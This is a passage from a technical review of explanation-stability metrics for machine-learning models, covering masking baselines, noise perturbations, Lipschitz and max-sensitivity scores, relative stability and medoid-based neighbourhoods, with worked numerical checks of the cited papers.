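Zero performs poorly as a baseline in much of this work. Sarpong and Commey call it "often pathological" because measuring from zero conflates a feature's importance with its distance from zero. In an image, zero is black, and black pixels can carry information. The path from zero to the input may also begin among inputs unlike any in the training data, where training has not constrained the model's gradients. The mean is usually closer to real data but can still be atypical. For example, the mean of the ImageNet photographs is a uniform grey image. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI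 Attribution Methods* (2025) cites earlier comparisons in which zero gave poor and unreliable results and baselines suited to the domain, such as a mean image, did better.

*Guidelines* treats a baseline as a neutral input on the decision boundary, where the model favours neither class. Such a baseline makes sense as a reference point for an explanation, but it is less suitable for masking, because a copy with many masked features approaches the boundary and may change class. A prediction filter would then discard that copy.

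*Guidelines* also relays the difficulty that a baseline has to be a possible input, so a placeholder for a missing feature looks exactly like a real feature with that value. Suppose 80% of loan applicants have never defaulted and the tester masks the number of past defaults with its median, zero. The mask changes nothing for those applicants, so with a reported masking rate of 0.1, the feature changes in only 2% of copies across the dataset.

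*Back to the Baseline* (2025) examines deletion and insertion tests, which replace features with a baseline, or restore them, in order of importance and track the model's output. It finds that the ranking of attribution methods depends heavily on the choice of baseline. These tests measure faithfulness, but they give the model partly masked inputs, as MESD does.

*GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026), which introduces an explainer for time series, found a smaller effect when it compared mean and zero masking on one dataset whose features have very different scales. Switching from the mean to zero lowered its two evaluation measures by 4% and 7%, and the paper concludes that the method is not highly sensitive to the masking baseline. A separate test on four datasets kept the input fixed and changed only the background records that supply an explainer's replacement values. KernelSHAP's attributions varied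 most, so the explainer's reference data can cause drift even when the input is not perturbed.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* tested twelve baselines inside the explainer and found that their effect on stability varied between networks with no systematic pattern. Replacing zero with the mean of each colour channel lowered one reported figure from 1.601 to 1.413 on one network but raised it from 1.066 to 2.741 on another. So if changing the baseline makes no difference on one model, that is weak evidence that it will make no difference on another. Repeating the stability test with two baselines that differ substantially in the features' own units would be more informative.

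### Shuffling, median insertion and noise

In *Towards Quality Measures for xAI algorithms* (2024), Pawlicki tested SHAP on four datasets with Gaussian noise, median insertion (masking with the median as baseline) and random shuffling of values, each at four strengths. According to Conti and colleagues, Pawlicki concluded that shuffling affected SHAP's stability most and that stability varied between datasets, probably because the datasets differ in complexity.

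Some of shuffling's effect may come simply from how far it moves the data. If shuffling replaces a standardised feature's value with the value from another randomly chosen record, the squared change averages 2. Masking with the mean gives an average of 1. Masking with the median gives 1 plus the squared distance between the median and the mean. This total is at most 2, because the median and the mean are never more than one standard deviation apart. At equal masking rates, shuffling therefore moves the data at least as far on average as masking with the median, and usually nearly twice as far in squared distance.

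Gaussian noise would need σ = 0.45 on every feature to displace records as much as shuffling 10% of values does. A fair comparison would match the displacements first and then measure which perturbation causes more drift. Shuffling has one practical advantage over the other two, which is that every value it inserts comes from a real record.

### Scales, categories and correlated features

A single σ makes sense only if the features share a scale. Standardising the features achieves this. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* scales the noise to each feature's spread, which has the same effect. A third option is to ask people who know the data what counts as a small change.

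*Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions* varied features in their original units for a model that assesses goodwill claims on car repairs. It changed mileage by up to 100, vehicle age by one month, and labour and parts costs by 10 each. These steps are easy to interpret, but they are far from equal relative to each feature's spread. One month is 3.8% of the interquartile range of vehicle age (the spread of the middle half of the records), while 100 is 0.14% of the interquartile range of mileage. An explanation may therefore seem robust to mileage only because mileage was varied much less relative to its spread. The paper gives the interquartile ranges next to the step sizes, so readers can see the difference.

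Models usually receive a categorical feature such as occupation as a set of columns, with a 1 in the column for the applicant's occupation and 0 in the rest. Gaussian noise turns these into values like 1.07 and −0.04, which no real applicant would have. If a decision tree splits such a column at 0.5, noise with σ = 0.1 will almost never change which branch it takes, since the value would have to move by five standard deviations to cross the threshold. The explanation then looks stable with respect to occupation because the test never changed the occupation.

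Masking these columns one at a time causes other problems. A zero baseline can leave the applicant with no occupation, and a mean baseline can leave them with a fraction of one, such as 0.3. If more than half the records share an occupation, the median of its column is 1, so masking it with a median baseline can give an applicant with a different occupation two occupations.

Standardising makes rare categories especially awkward to mask. If 1% of applicants have a certain occupation, its standardised column is about 9.9 for them. Masking that column with the mean at $p_m$ = 0.1 adds 9.9 to their expected squared displacement, eight times the average for all 12 features in the earlier calculation. People in rare categories would then tend to get lower scores even if the explainer were exact, which is a serious drawback in a measure meant to compare small groups. It would be safer to treat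 the occupation columns as one feature and replace them together with the category from a real record.

Correlated features raise a different problem, because independent noise and independent masks ignore the correlation. Suppose income and savings are standardised and normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, and an applicant is two standard deviations above the mean on both. Among people with the same savings, income averages 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.44. Masking the applicant's income with the overall mean sets it to 0, more than four of these smaller standard deviations below the average for people with those savings. Noise with σ = 0.1 typically moves income by only about a quarter of the smaller standard deviation.

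The same problem arises whenever the explainer removes a feature. One remedy is conditional removal, which fills in the missing feature with values that are typical given the others, but Lin and colleagues show that this weakens the stability guarantee. In their bound, $L$ becomes $L+2BM$, where $B$ limits the size of the model's output and $M$ measures how quickly the typical values of the missing features change with the known ones. For two standardised normal features, their formula gives $M$ = 0 with no correlation, 1.5 with a correlation of 0.9 and 5.0 with a correlation of 0.99. For a model that outputs probabilities, $B$ = 1, so a correlation of 0.99 adds 10 to $L$. These are worst-case limits, and typical changes in the explanation may be much smaller, but explanations that account for correlations can be more sensitive to the input because the filled-in values change with it.

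### Soft stability: masking with a fixed explanation

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, use masking in a different test, which never recomputes the attribution. They keep the top 25% of features as the explanation, mask the rest, and record the model's prediction. They then reveal up to $r$ of the masked features at random and measure how often the prediction stays the same, a proportion they call the stability rate. In one example, the patches that LIME selected from a photograph were enough for the model to recognise a loggerhead sea turtle, but revealing three more changed the prediction to a coral reef. Because the stability rate is a proportion, 738 random draws are enough to estimate it to within 0.05 with at least 95% confidence, whatever the model or the number of features. On image classifiers, LIME and SHAP had higher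 stability rates than gradient-based methods, while on a language model the differences were less clear. A high rate means that the prediction usually stays the same when a few more features are revealed, not that the explainer would select the same features again for a slightly different input, which is what drift measures.

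## Worst-case scores: local Lipschitz, max-sensitivity and relative stability

MESD averages over the perturbed copies, whereas three older scores use only the value from the worst neighbour. They measure instability, so lower is better and 0 is perfect.

### The local Lipschitz ratio

In 2018 Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the input, and reporting the largest ratio near $x$:

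$$\hat{L}(x)=\max_{\tilde{x}\in B_\epsilon(x)}\frac{\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(\tilde{x})\rVert_2}{\lVert x-\tilde{x}\rVert_2}.$$

Here $B_\epsilon(x)$ is a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x$. The ball is small because there is no reason to expect similar explanations for very different inputs. They set $\epsilon=0.1$, but searched a box in which each feature can move by up to 0.1, because a box is much easier to search.

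Finding the worst neighbour is difficult because many explainers are not differentiable, so the search cannot follow a gradient, and every candidate needs a fresh explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new candidate based on the earlier ones. They allowed 200 evaluations per input, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. A smaller budget tends to make a method look more stable, because the search is less likely to find its worst neighbour. Even so, methods that perturb the input, such as LIME, scored as less stable overall than gradient-based methods.

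In one example, a ResNet image classifier labelled a photograph a bull mastiff with probability 0.7308. The search found a perturbed version that looked almost identical and received the same label with probability 0.7307, but the gradient maps of the two images were very different. Even a prediction filter with a strict limit on changes in confidence would keep this perturbation. The example shows that such perturbations exist, but not that they are common, because the search required too much computation to run on more than a few photographs. In a simpler test on handwritten digits, without any search, ordinary Gaussian noise barely changed the classifier's probabilities but changed the explanations considerably. The largest changes were in explanations from LIME and from occlusion, which covers parts of an image and records the change in output.

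For categorical data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use only real records, so the neighbours of $x$ are the test records within $\epsilon$ of it. They applied this to a logistic regression on COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset, with about 600 test records. The calculation is trivial because there are finitely many neighbours, but there can easily be none. If each category has its own column, two records that differ in one category are 1.41 apart. A radius of 0.1 then excludes every record with a different category, so the tester needs a larger radius or another coding.

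The ratio depends on units, although Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe it as unitless. In the four-feature linear model from earlier, the exact contribution of feature $j$ changes by $w_j$ when the feature changes by one unit, so the largest ratio is 0.8, the largest weight. If the model's output were ten times larger, the ratio would be 8. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value is ideal and use the ratio only to compare methods, but SHAP and LIME can differ in units, so a lower ratio for one of them is not evidence of greater stability.

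The ratio is still in use. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) uses it with a Euclidean ball. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) tested how reliable ten measures of explanation quality were for aerial and satellite images. The ten included this ratio and average sensitivity, which is the mean drift over the neighbourhood. They found that robustness measures were more consistent than faithfulness measures.

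One likely reason is that faithfulness measures often replace parts of the image with a baseline, which can have unexpected effects that slight noise avoids. In an example from Klotz and colleagues, blacking out a patch of farmland *raised* the model's probability for agricultural land from 0.90 to 0.99.

### Max-sensitivity

The local Lipschitz ratio has no upper limit when explanations can jump. Gradients can jump in networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. For example, the gradient of $f(x)=\max(0,x)$ is 0 below zero and 1 above it. An input of 0.001 and a neighbour just below zero are barely more than 0.001 apart, but their gradients differ by 1, so the ratio approaches 1,000. For an input of 0.00001, it approaches 100,000. Decision trees produce similar jumps at their splits. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola explained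 random forests in their experiments on tabular data, so some of the ratios may mainly reflect how close an input was to a split.

Yeh and colleagues dropped the division. Their max-sensitivity is the largest drift within a radius $r$:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x,r)=\max_{\lVert\tilde{x}-x\rVert\le r}\lVert\phi(\tilde{x})-\phi(x)\rVert.$$

In the ReLU example, max-sensitivity equals 1 for both inputs. It is finite whenever the attributions are bounded, and random sampling gives a reasonable estimate. However, it does not reflect how near the jump is. With $r=0.1$, an input of 0.09 also scores 1, although it has to move 90 times as far as an input of 0.001 before its explanation changes.

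Yeh and colleagues drew 50 random perturbations per image, changing no pixel value by more than 0.1, and averaged the scores of 50 images. Before scoring, they rescaled every explanation to a Euclidean length of 1, which removes the dependence on output units and limits the score to 2.

Recent papers compute these scores differently. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, adds uniform noise separately to each type of input and reports both the maximum and the mean drift. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) considers only neighbours with the same prediction as the original input. Because this filter only removes neighbours, it can lower the maximum but can't raise it, though it can move a mean in either direction.

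A score's name does not always match its formula. *FRInGe* (2026), which introduces a variant of Integrated Gradients, reports a score called Max Sensitivity that divides the drift by the length of the perturbation. This score is therefore a local Lipschitz ratio, estimated from 10 random perturbations with $r=0.02$, so its values are not comparable with those of Yeh and colleagues.

For random noise on images, though, the division hardly affects how methods compare on the same model. A value drawn uniformly between $-r$ and $r$ has a mean square of $r^2/3$. A colour image of $s$ by $s$ pixels contains $3s^2$ values, so the length of the perturbation is close to

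$$\sqrt{3s^2\cdot\frac{r^2}{3}}=rs.$$

With so many values, this length barely varies from one draw to the next. For $s=224$ and $r=0.1$ it is 22.4. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* reports both scores for a ResNet101 network. Integrated Gradients has a max-sensitivity of 0.687 and a Lipschitz ratio of 0.0307, while SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, has 0.139 and 0.0062. For both methods, the max-sensitivity is 22.4 times the Lipschitz ratio, so reporting the ratio as well adds no information. The two scores are less redundant when a search can choose short perturbations, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's could.

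### Constant explanations and smoothing

A constant explanation gets a perfect score on any perturbation test, as noted earlier. For max-sensitivity the proof takes one line: if $\phi(x)=c$ for every input, every difference is $c-c=0$, and no distance can be lower than that. (A later section gives measured scores for constant explainers.)

This raises the worry that any reduction in sensitivity pushes an explanation towards a useless constant. Yeh and colleagues give two kinds of argument against it. One is that too much sensitivity reduces faithfulness. If the output change implied by an attribution varies a lot between nearby inputs while the actual change hardly varies, the two cannot match everywhere. They derive a lower bound from this, which shows that when an explanation is much more sensitive than the model, its infidelity must be large somewhere in the neighbourhood. However, low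 sensitivity does not guarantee low infidelity.

The other argument is that smoothing can improve both. Smoothing replaces the explanation at $x$ with a weighted average of the explanations around it:

$$\phi_k(x)=\int \phi(z)\,k(x,z)\,dz,$$

where the weights $k(x,z)$ add up to 1. With gradients and Gaussian weights, this is SmoothGrad.

Yeh and colleagues prove that the max-sensitivity of the smoothed explanation is at most the average max-sensitivity of the original explanation at the surrounding points. When the input moves, the smoothed explanation changes by the average of the changes at those points. These changes may partly cancel, so the length of their average is at most their average length. The direction that changes the explanation most also tends to differ from point to point, so a single perturbation usually can't cause the largest change at all of them.

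A second theorem limits the infidelity of the smoothed explanation to

$$\frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}}$$

times the original explanation's average infidelity over the surrounding points. $C_1$ is small when the model varies much less than the explanation does between those points. $C_2$ is at most 1, and it is small when the explanation's errors at different points have opposite signs and cancel. For example, $C_1=0.04$ and $C_2=0.3$ give a factor of 0.5, so smoothing at least halves the infidelity relative to that average. The theorem as stated allows $C_1$ up to 0.71, but the bound makes sense only below 0.25, where the denominator is positive.

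Yeh and colleagues illustrate the effect with a function of two features, $a$ and $b$, whose gradient alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) in stripes. At (20, 11.9) the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), so $b$ appears to have no influence, but raising $b$ by 4 raises the output by 2. At the nearby point (20, 12.1), the gradient is (0, 1). The average gradient over a wide area is about (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts the rise of 2. This average is also almost the same everywhere, so here the smoothed explanation is both more stable and more faithful.

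The experiment on MNIST handwritten digits gave the same result. Smoothing reduced the plain gradient's sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. For Integrated Gradients, sensitivity fell from 0.77 to 0.22 and infidelity from 2.75 to 1.52. These results show that making an explanation more stable need not make it less faithful.

Yeh and colleagues report that smoothing improves both sensitivity and infidelity for every method and dataset, but some entries in their own results did not change. On CIFAR-10, the sensitivity of the gradient multiplied by the input stayed at 1.15, while infidelity fell from 15.99 to 13.94. When they widened the smoothing radius on MNIST from 0.1 to 2.0, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then rose. A tester who chose the radius by sensitivity alone would therefore widen it past the point where infidelity was lowest.

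Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, worked out how quickly a smoothed explanation can change. They prove that SmoothGrad and a version of LIME for continuous features give the same explanation in expectation, and that its Lipschitz constant is at most

$$\frac{G}{2\sigma},$$

where $G$ is the largest gradient of the model and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the smoothing noise. The 2 in the denominator appears to be too generous. For $f(x)=|x|$, where $G=1$, the smoothed gradient changes at a rate of $0.80/\sigma$ at zero, which exceeds $0.50/\sigma$. A constant of $0.80\,G/\sigma$ is safe, and the main conclusion survives: doubling the smoothing noise halves the limit on how fast the explanation can change.

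Their test drew 10 neighbours per record with noise of standard deviation 0.1, took the largest L1 distance between explanations, and averaged these maxima over the test set. The average approached zero as the explainers used more samples. This is unsurprising because the smoothing noise had a standard deviation of 1, ten times that of the test noise, so neighbouring inputs had almost the same smoothing region. With standardised features, a $\sigma$ of 1 also means that the explanation describes the model's average behaviour over a region about one standard deviation wide in each feature. A researcher studying the model may want that, but a loan applicant is probably more interested in how the model behaves close to their own application.

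Changing the model can also improve the scores. Yeh and colleagues compared an ordinary digit classifier with one trained on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause mistakes. For the gradient multiplied by the input, sensitivity fell from 2.32 with the ordinary classifier to 0.21 with the other, and infidelity fell from 2.42 to 0.36. The scores therefore depend on the model as well as the explainer. The 2.32 is above the maximum for explanations of length 1, so this comparison must have used a different scale from the main experiment.

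### Relative stability

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) raised the objection cited earlier, that a model may behave differently on two nearby inputs, in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-Based Explanations*. They trained a small neural network to separate two classes of points arranged in circles. Some perturbed points kept the original's predicted class, but their representations inside the network were far from the original's and closer to those of the other class. The network reached the same answer in a different way, and an accurate explanation might reflect that.

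Their relative stability scores therefore compare the percentage change in the explanation with one of three other changes:

$$\max_{\tilde{x}}\ \frac{\left\lVert\dfrac{\phi(x)-\phi(\tilde{x})}{\phi(x)}\right\rVert_p}{\max(\Delta,\ \epsilon_{\min})}.$$

The division inside the norm is feature by feature, $\epsilon_{\min}$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and the maximum covers only neighbours with the same predicted class. The three versions differ in $\Delta$:

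| Score | What $\Delta$ measures |
|---|---|
| Relative input stability | Percentage change in the input features |
| Relative representation stability | Percentage change in the model's internal representation |
| Relative output stability | Absolute change in the logits, the model's raw outputs before conversion to probabilities |

Percentages allow comparisons between explainers with different units. For a linear model with a baseline of zero, the exact attribution is $w_jx_j$, so a 5% rise in a feature produces a 5% rise in its attribution. Relative input stability is therefore exactly 1 for every perturbation, whatever the weights or output units. Masking a feature changes both its value and its attribution by 100%, so the ratio is again 1 whether or not the feature is important. In the earlier sections, MESD for the same exact explainer ranged from 0.64 to 0.97 depending on which feature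 the tester masked.

This works only when the baseline is zero. Suppose a linear model adds 0.0001 to its output for each pound of income above a baseline of £30,000. An applicant who earns £30,010 has an income attribution of 0.001. Perturbing the income to £30,110 raises the attribution to 0.011. The change of 0.01 is negligible, but it counts as an increase of 1,000%. Income rose by only 0.33%, so the ratio is about 3,000 even though the explanation is exactly right. Standardising income around £30,000 would fix this case by moving the baseline to zero, but attributions can also be close to zero because a feature has little effect or because its effects cancel out.

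Relative output stability can also penalize an explanation for changing correctly, because an unchanged output doesn't mean the explanation should stay the same. In the four-feature linear model, raising feature 1 from 1 to 1.05 adds 0.04 to its contribution, and lowering feature 2 from −0.5 to −0.6 subtracts 0.04 from its contribution, so the output stays at 1.54. The exact explanation still has to change, by 5% for feature 1 and 20% for feature 2. The score is then $0.206/\epsilon_{\min}$, or 206 if $\epsilon_{\min}$ is 0.001.

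Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues tested a logistic regression and a neural network on each of three datasets, which covered credit risk, bail decisions and income. For each dataset, they explained 100 test records and 50 perturbations of each record. To keep the perturbed records realistic, they added slight noise to continuous features and resampled binary features with a small probability. The seven explanation methods were the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, gradient times input, LIME, SHAP and a control that assigned importance at random.

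No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad did best, beating the others by an average of 12.7% on the scores that account for the model's behaviour. This lead is hard to interpret because the paper plots the logarithms of the scores and does not specify whether the percentage refers to the logarithms or the scores. The paper also reports that relative input stability had lower medians than the other two versions for every method. Each version divides by a different quantity, so the lower values do not show that explanations are more stable with respect to inputs.

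*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients* computes all three kinds of worst-case score from the same 50 perturbations per image. For relative input stability, it divides the length of the change in the explanation by the length of the explanation, which prevents one tiny attribution from dominating the score. If a vector moves from (0.50, 0.001) to (0.50, 0.011), the second attribution changes by 1,000%, while the vector as a whole changes by 2%.

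The ranking of methods depended on the score. By max-sensitivity, SmoothGrad was more stable than Integrated Gradients on all six networks. By relative input stability, it was less stable on two of them, including ResNet101, where it scored 102 against 30 for Integrated Gradients. SmoothGrad's explanations on ResNet101 moved about a fifth as far as those of Integrated Gradients, but the two sets of scores imply that they were also roughly a seventeenth as long, so they moved more relative to their length.

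### Why a sampled maximum grows with the number of samples

Testers usually estimate a worst-case score from a few random neighbours. Sampling another neighbour can raise the maximum but never lower it, so the expected maximum rises with the number of neighbours. The expected value of the mean stays the same, and its estimate becomes more precise.

Suppose 2% of the perturbations in a neighbourhood shift the explanation by 1 and the rest leave it unchanged. The expected maximum over $K$ draws is the probability of drawing at least one perturbation that shifts the explanation, $1-0.98^K$.

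| Number of draws | Expected maximum | Expected mean |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| 200 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

A reported maximum is hard to interpret without the number of draws. *FRInGe* uses 10 draws and Yeh and colleagues use 50, so the same explainer could look more than three times as unstable in Yeh and colleagues' test, even if the tests were otherwise identical.

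*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) reports both the mean and the maximum deviation over 20 draws per record for LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets. It includes the maximum because a single large deviation can matter in high-stakes decisions, though 20 draws will often miss a rare one.

Pereira and colleagues set the noise's lower bound at 0.01 and its upper bound at 0.05. If these are the limits of what they add to each feature, every feature moves up, so the test covers only one corner of the neighbourhood. Noise this small also never changes a category. They conclude that a dataset's complexity and the distribution of its features seem to be the main influences on explanation quality. For the sensitivity scores, part of that influence could come from the test itself. The datasets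 have between 4 and 1,776 features, and the same noise per feature moves a record with 1,776 features about 21 times as far as a record with 4.

The directed search in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients* can find neighbours with much larger drift than random sampling finds at the same radius. It takes 100 steps from each of three starting points. For Integrated Gradients, the largest drift rose from 0.687 with random sampling to 2.04 with the search on ResNet101, and from 0.346 to 1.27 on EfficientNet.

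But the search is not guaranteed to find the worst neighbour either. It maximizes the change in the explanation's direction, while the scores measure distance. For the paper's own method on ResNet101, the search produced a relative input stability of 1.03, slightly lower than the 1.07 from random sampling. The true maximum is at least as large as both, so a tester who runs both should report the larger value.

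Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, avoid the maximum altogether. They define the astuteness of an explainer as the probability that two nearby inputs have explanations within a fixed multiple $\lambda$ of the distance between them:

$$A_{r,\lambda}=\Pr\big[d(\phi(x),\phi(x'))\le\lambda\,d(x,x')\ \big|\ d(x,x')\le r\big].$$

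Since $x$ and $x'$ are random draws from the data distribution, astuteness describes the explainer across the whole dataset rather than around one input. If 2% of nearby pairs exceed the limit, astuteness is 0.98, and the expected estimate is 0.98 however many pairs the tester draws. Astuteness doesn't measure how far a pair exceeds the limit, so a pair just over it counts the same as a pair whose explanations are completely reversed.

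Khan and colleagues also prove that smoother models make several explainers more astute. If a model has a Lipschitz constant of $L$ for all nearby pairs, SHAP with Euclidean distances has an astuteness of 1 at $\lambda=2\sqrt{n}\,L$, the same multiple as in the bound from Lin and colleagues. The probabilistic version also covers models that are smooth for most pairs but not all, which describes neural networks more realistically. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, making the models smoother improved astuteness for all three classes of explainer they studied.

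## Perturbing a table row towards real data: the medoid neighbourhood

Noise and masking can produce rows unlike any in the training data. Sarpong and Commey describe the model's behaviour on such rows as extrapolation. Good accuracy on real rows does not constrain this behaviour.

Suppose that standardised income and savings are equal for every real applicant. A model that outputs income and a model that outputs savings then give the same output for every applicant, so accuracy tests on this data cannot distinguish them. But exact attributions credit income in the first model and savings in the second, and noise that raises only income changes only the first model's output. Vascotto and colleagues cite a more general result by Anders and co-authors that, for any classifier, one can build another that behaves identically on the data but has manipulated explanations.

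### Moving part of the way towards a real record

Vascotto and colleagues avoid unrealistic rows by moving each row a short way towards a typical real one. They divide the validation data into clusters averaging 10 rows each. The most central row of a cluster is its medoid, which, unlike a mean, is an actual record. For each medoid, they list the nearest other medoids, five by default.

To perturb a row, they find its cluster and draw one medoid $x^M$ at random from that cluster's list. Each numerical feature moves part of the way towards it:

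$$\tilde{x}_j=(1-\bar\alpha)\,x_j+\bar\alpha\,x_j^M,\qquad \bar\alpha\sim\mathrm{Beta}\big(100\alpha,\ 100(1-\alpha)\big).$$

Each categorical feature takes the medoid's value with probability $\alpha_{cat}$ and otherwise stays the same. Both $\alpha_{cat}$ and $\alpha$, the setting for numerical features, default to 0.05. In the formula, $\alpha$ is the average fraction of the gap to the medoid's value that a numerical feature crosses, although the paper describes it as the probability of perturbing the feature. With $\alpha = 0.05$, about 95% of the fractions drawn lie between 0.02 and 0.10.

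Here is one applicant with a draw of exactly 0.05:

| Feature | Applicant | Medoid | Perturbed copy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Income | £30,000 | £36,000 | £30,300 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.395 |
| Credit history | 6 years | 10 years | 6.2 years |
| Savings | £4,000 | £9,000 | £4,250 |
| Housing | Rents | Owns | Rents (95%) or owns (5%) |

Income and savings rise together here because the medoid is a real person's row, with higher values for both. Independent noise would be just as likely to raise one and lower the other.

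The copy can still be unrealistic. A straight line between two real rows may cross a gap in the data, and a count such as past defaults can become 0.05. Categorical features change one at a time, so an applicant could get the medoid's job title but keep their own employment status. Vascotto and colleagues reduce the problem by removing highly correlated features beforehand. This also makes independent noise more realistic, so their experiments probably understate the harm it can do on strongly correlated data.

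A more serious limitation is that the test covers few directions. With five medoids on the list, the numerical features move towards at most five points. If all five medoids have higher incomes than the applicant, none of the 100 copies will have a lower income, even though the applicant may be worried about a small fall in income.

### Comparison with masking

Masking also moves features towards a target, but the target is the same baseline for everybody, and a masked feature goes all the way there. The medoid method picks a target near the row and goes about 5% of the way. For a numerical feature one standard deviation from its target, a masking rate of 0.05 gives an average squared movement of 0.05. With α = 0.05 the figure is

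$$\mathbb{E}[\bar\alpha^2]=0.05^2+\frac{0.05\times0.95}{101}\approx0.003,$$

or about 17 times less.

A small step towards a medoid also lowers an exact explainer's score only slightly, and much less than masking a feature does. In the four-feature linear model from earlier, moving the input (1, −0.5, 2, 0.3) 5% of the way towards a medoid at (0.6, 0.1, 1.4, 0.5) changes the exact attributions from (0.80, −0.20, 1.00, −0.06) to (0.784, −0.188, 0.985, −0.062). Their ranking is unchanged, so the Spearman correlation is 1. The MESD formula would give this copy 0.995, against 0.62 for a copy with feature 3 masked exactly.

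### The random alternative

Vascotto and colleagues also build a random neighbourhood by adding Gaussian noise to the standardised numerical features and, with probability $\gamma_{cat}$, replacing a category with a different one chosen at random. By default, σ and $\gamma_{cat}$ are both 0.05. They compare the two methods on the Swiss roll, an artificial dataset whose points lie on a rolled-up sheet. Noise with σ = 0.05 pushes copies off the sheet, while the medoid method keeps them on it even with α = 0.3.

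Both methods default to 0.05, but these defaults do not give perturbations of the same size. Noise moves each numerical feature by a root mean square of 0.05 standard deviations. The medoid method moves it that far only if the medoid is about 0.92 standard deviations away on each feature. The Adult census data has 1,000 medoids and five numerical features, so nearby medoids are probably much closer than that.

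The two kinds of copies also differ in how often their categories change. Adult has seven categorical features, so about 30% of random copies have at least one new category. At most about 30% of medoid copies do, because copying a category from the medoid has no effect when the row already has it. The medoid neighbourhood therefore probably perturbs Adult rows less, which would raise its stability scores even if its rows were no more realistic.

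### What the 95% rule controls

With either method, Vascotto and colleagues generate 100 neighbours per row and apply the prediction filter. They tune the settings for each dataset so that the average retention rate, the share of neighbours that pass, is at least 95%. *Can you trust your explanations?* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the paper, used a target of 97%.

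The rule prevents perturbations so large that many neighbours cross a decision boundary, but it sets no minimum size. As α approaches zero, every neighbour keeps its class, and an explainer that varies smoothly approaches a perfect score. The 2024 version warns that overly restrictive settings produce very high scores and overly loose ones produce meaningless comparisons. A target range, such as 94% to 96%, would guard against both.

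The rule also does not fix how far the rows move. The noise scales chosen for the eight datasets range from 0.001 on Ocean, which classifies ocean regions, to 0.1 on Cancer. With σ = 0.001, the medoid method moves a row further than the noise does unless the medoid is within 0.02 standard deviations of the row on each feature. So the medoid neighbourhood is almost certainly larger than the noise neighbourhood on Ocean, while it is probably smaller on Adult. Comparing their scores does not isolate the effect of realism on either dataset.

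The average can also hide the rows that matter most. If 90% of applicants keep all their neighbours and 10% keep half, average retention is 95%, but the second group's scores describe only half of the neighbourhood. The problem can be worse for rare classes. If 99% of rows belong to one class and keep 96% of their neighbours on average, the overall average satisfies the rule even if every row in the rare class loses all its neighbours.

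In *Beyond single-model XAI*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) applied the medoid neighbourhood to a nearest-neighbour classifier, a random forest and a neural network together. For their combined explanation, they kept a neighbour only if none of the three predictions changed. They describe settings that retain at least 95% of neighbours on average for the three models. At most 15% could then fail the joint filter, so at least 85% should remain. They report 89% for Bank (a marketing dataset), 84% for Cancer, 78% for White Wine, 77% for Adult and 67% for Heloc (credit applications). Four of these five figures are below 85%, so the models cannot have averaged 95% on the test rows of those datasets.

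Retention also varied within datasets. On Bank it was 91% for rows where the three models predicted the same class, but 49% for the ten rows where the random forest disagreed with the other two. Vascotto and colleagues suggest using the size of the filtered neighbourhood as another measure of robustness. Reporting it for each row would at least show which scores are computed from few neighbours.

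### How many explanations pass at 0.80

The main experiments used Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Layerwise Relevance Propagation (LRP) to explain neural networks. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, and LRP distributes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer. An ensemble averages the feature rankings from the three methods and penalises features whose attributions differ in sign between methods. For a categorical feature, Vascotto and colleagues keep only the attribution of the row's own category, so a feature with many categories does not dominate the ranking.

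A row's stability score is the average Spearman correlation between its explanation and those of its neighbours. Vascotto and colleagues call a row robust if both its own score and a score predicted from similar validation rows pass a threshold of 0.80. If only its own score passes, the row is "uncertain", because its explanation looks stable but those of similar rows do not.

With the ensemble, between 62% and 79% of test rows were robust on six of the eight datasets, but only 7.5% were robust on White Wine and none on Mushroom. These shares depend heavily on how the explanations are combined. A simple average of the three attribution vectors raised the share on White Wine to 56.5% and lowered it on Bank from 65.2% to 44.6%.

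These shares also changed between versions of the paper. At the same threshold and with the same listed perturbation settings, 92.9% of Bank rows were robust in the 2024 version and 65.2% in the revision. With a drop that large, it is risky to treat the share as a fixed property of a dataset or an explainer.

Mushroom is an odd case because all three networks trained on it reached 100% accuracy. Vascotto and colleagues attribute the low shares to the common threshold and would use lower ones for some datasets. They set each dataset's threshold at the first inflection point of its curve of robust shares. But this threshold depends on the explainer's own scores, so passing it is weaker evidence that an explanation is stable enough to use.

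### Checking the scores against disagreement between models

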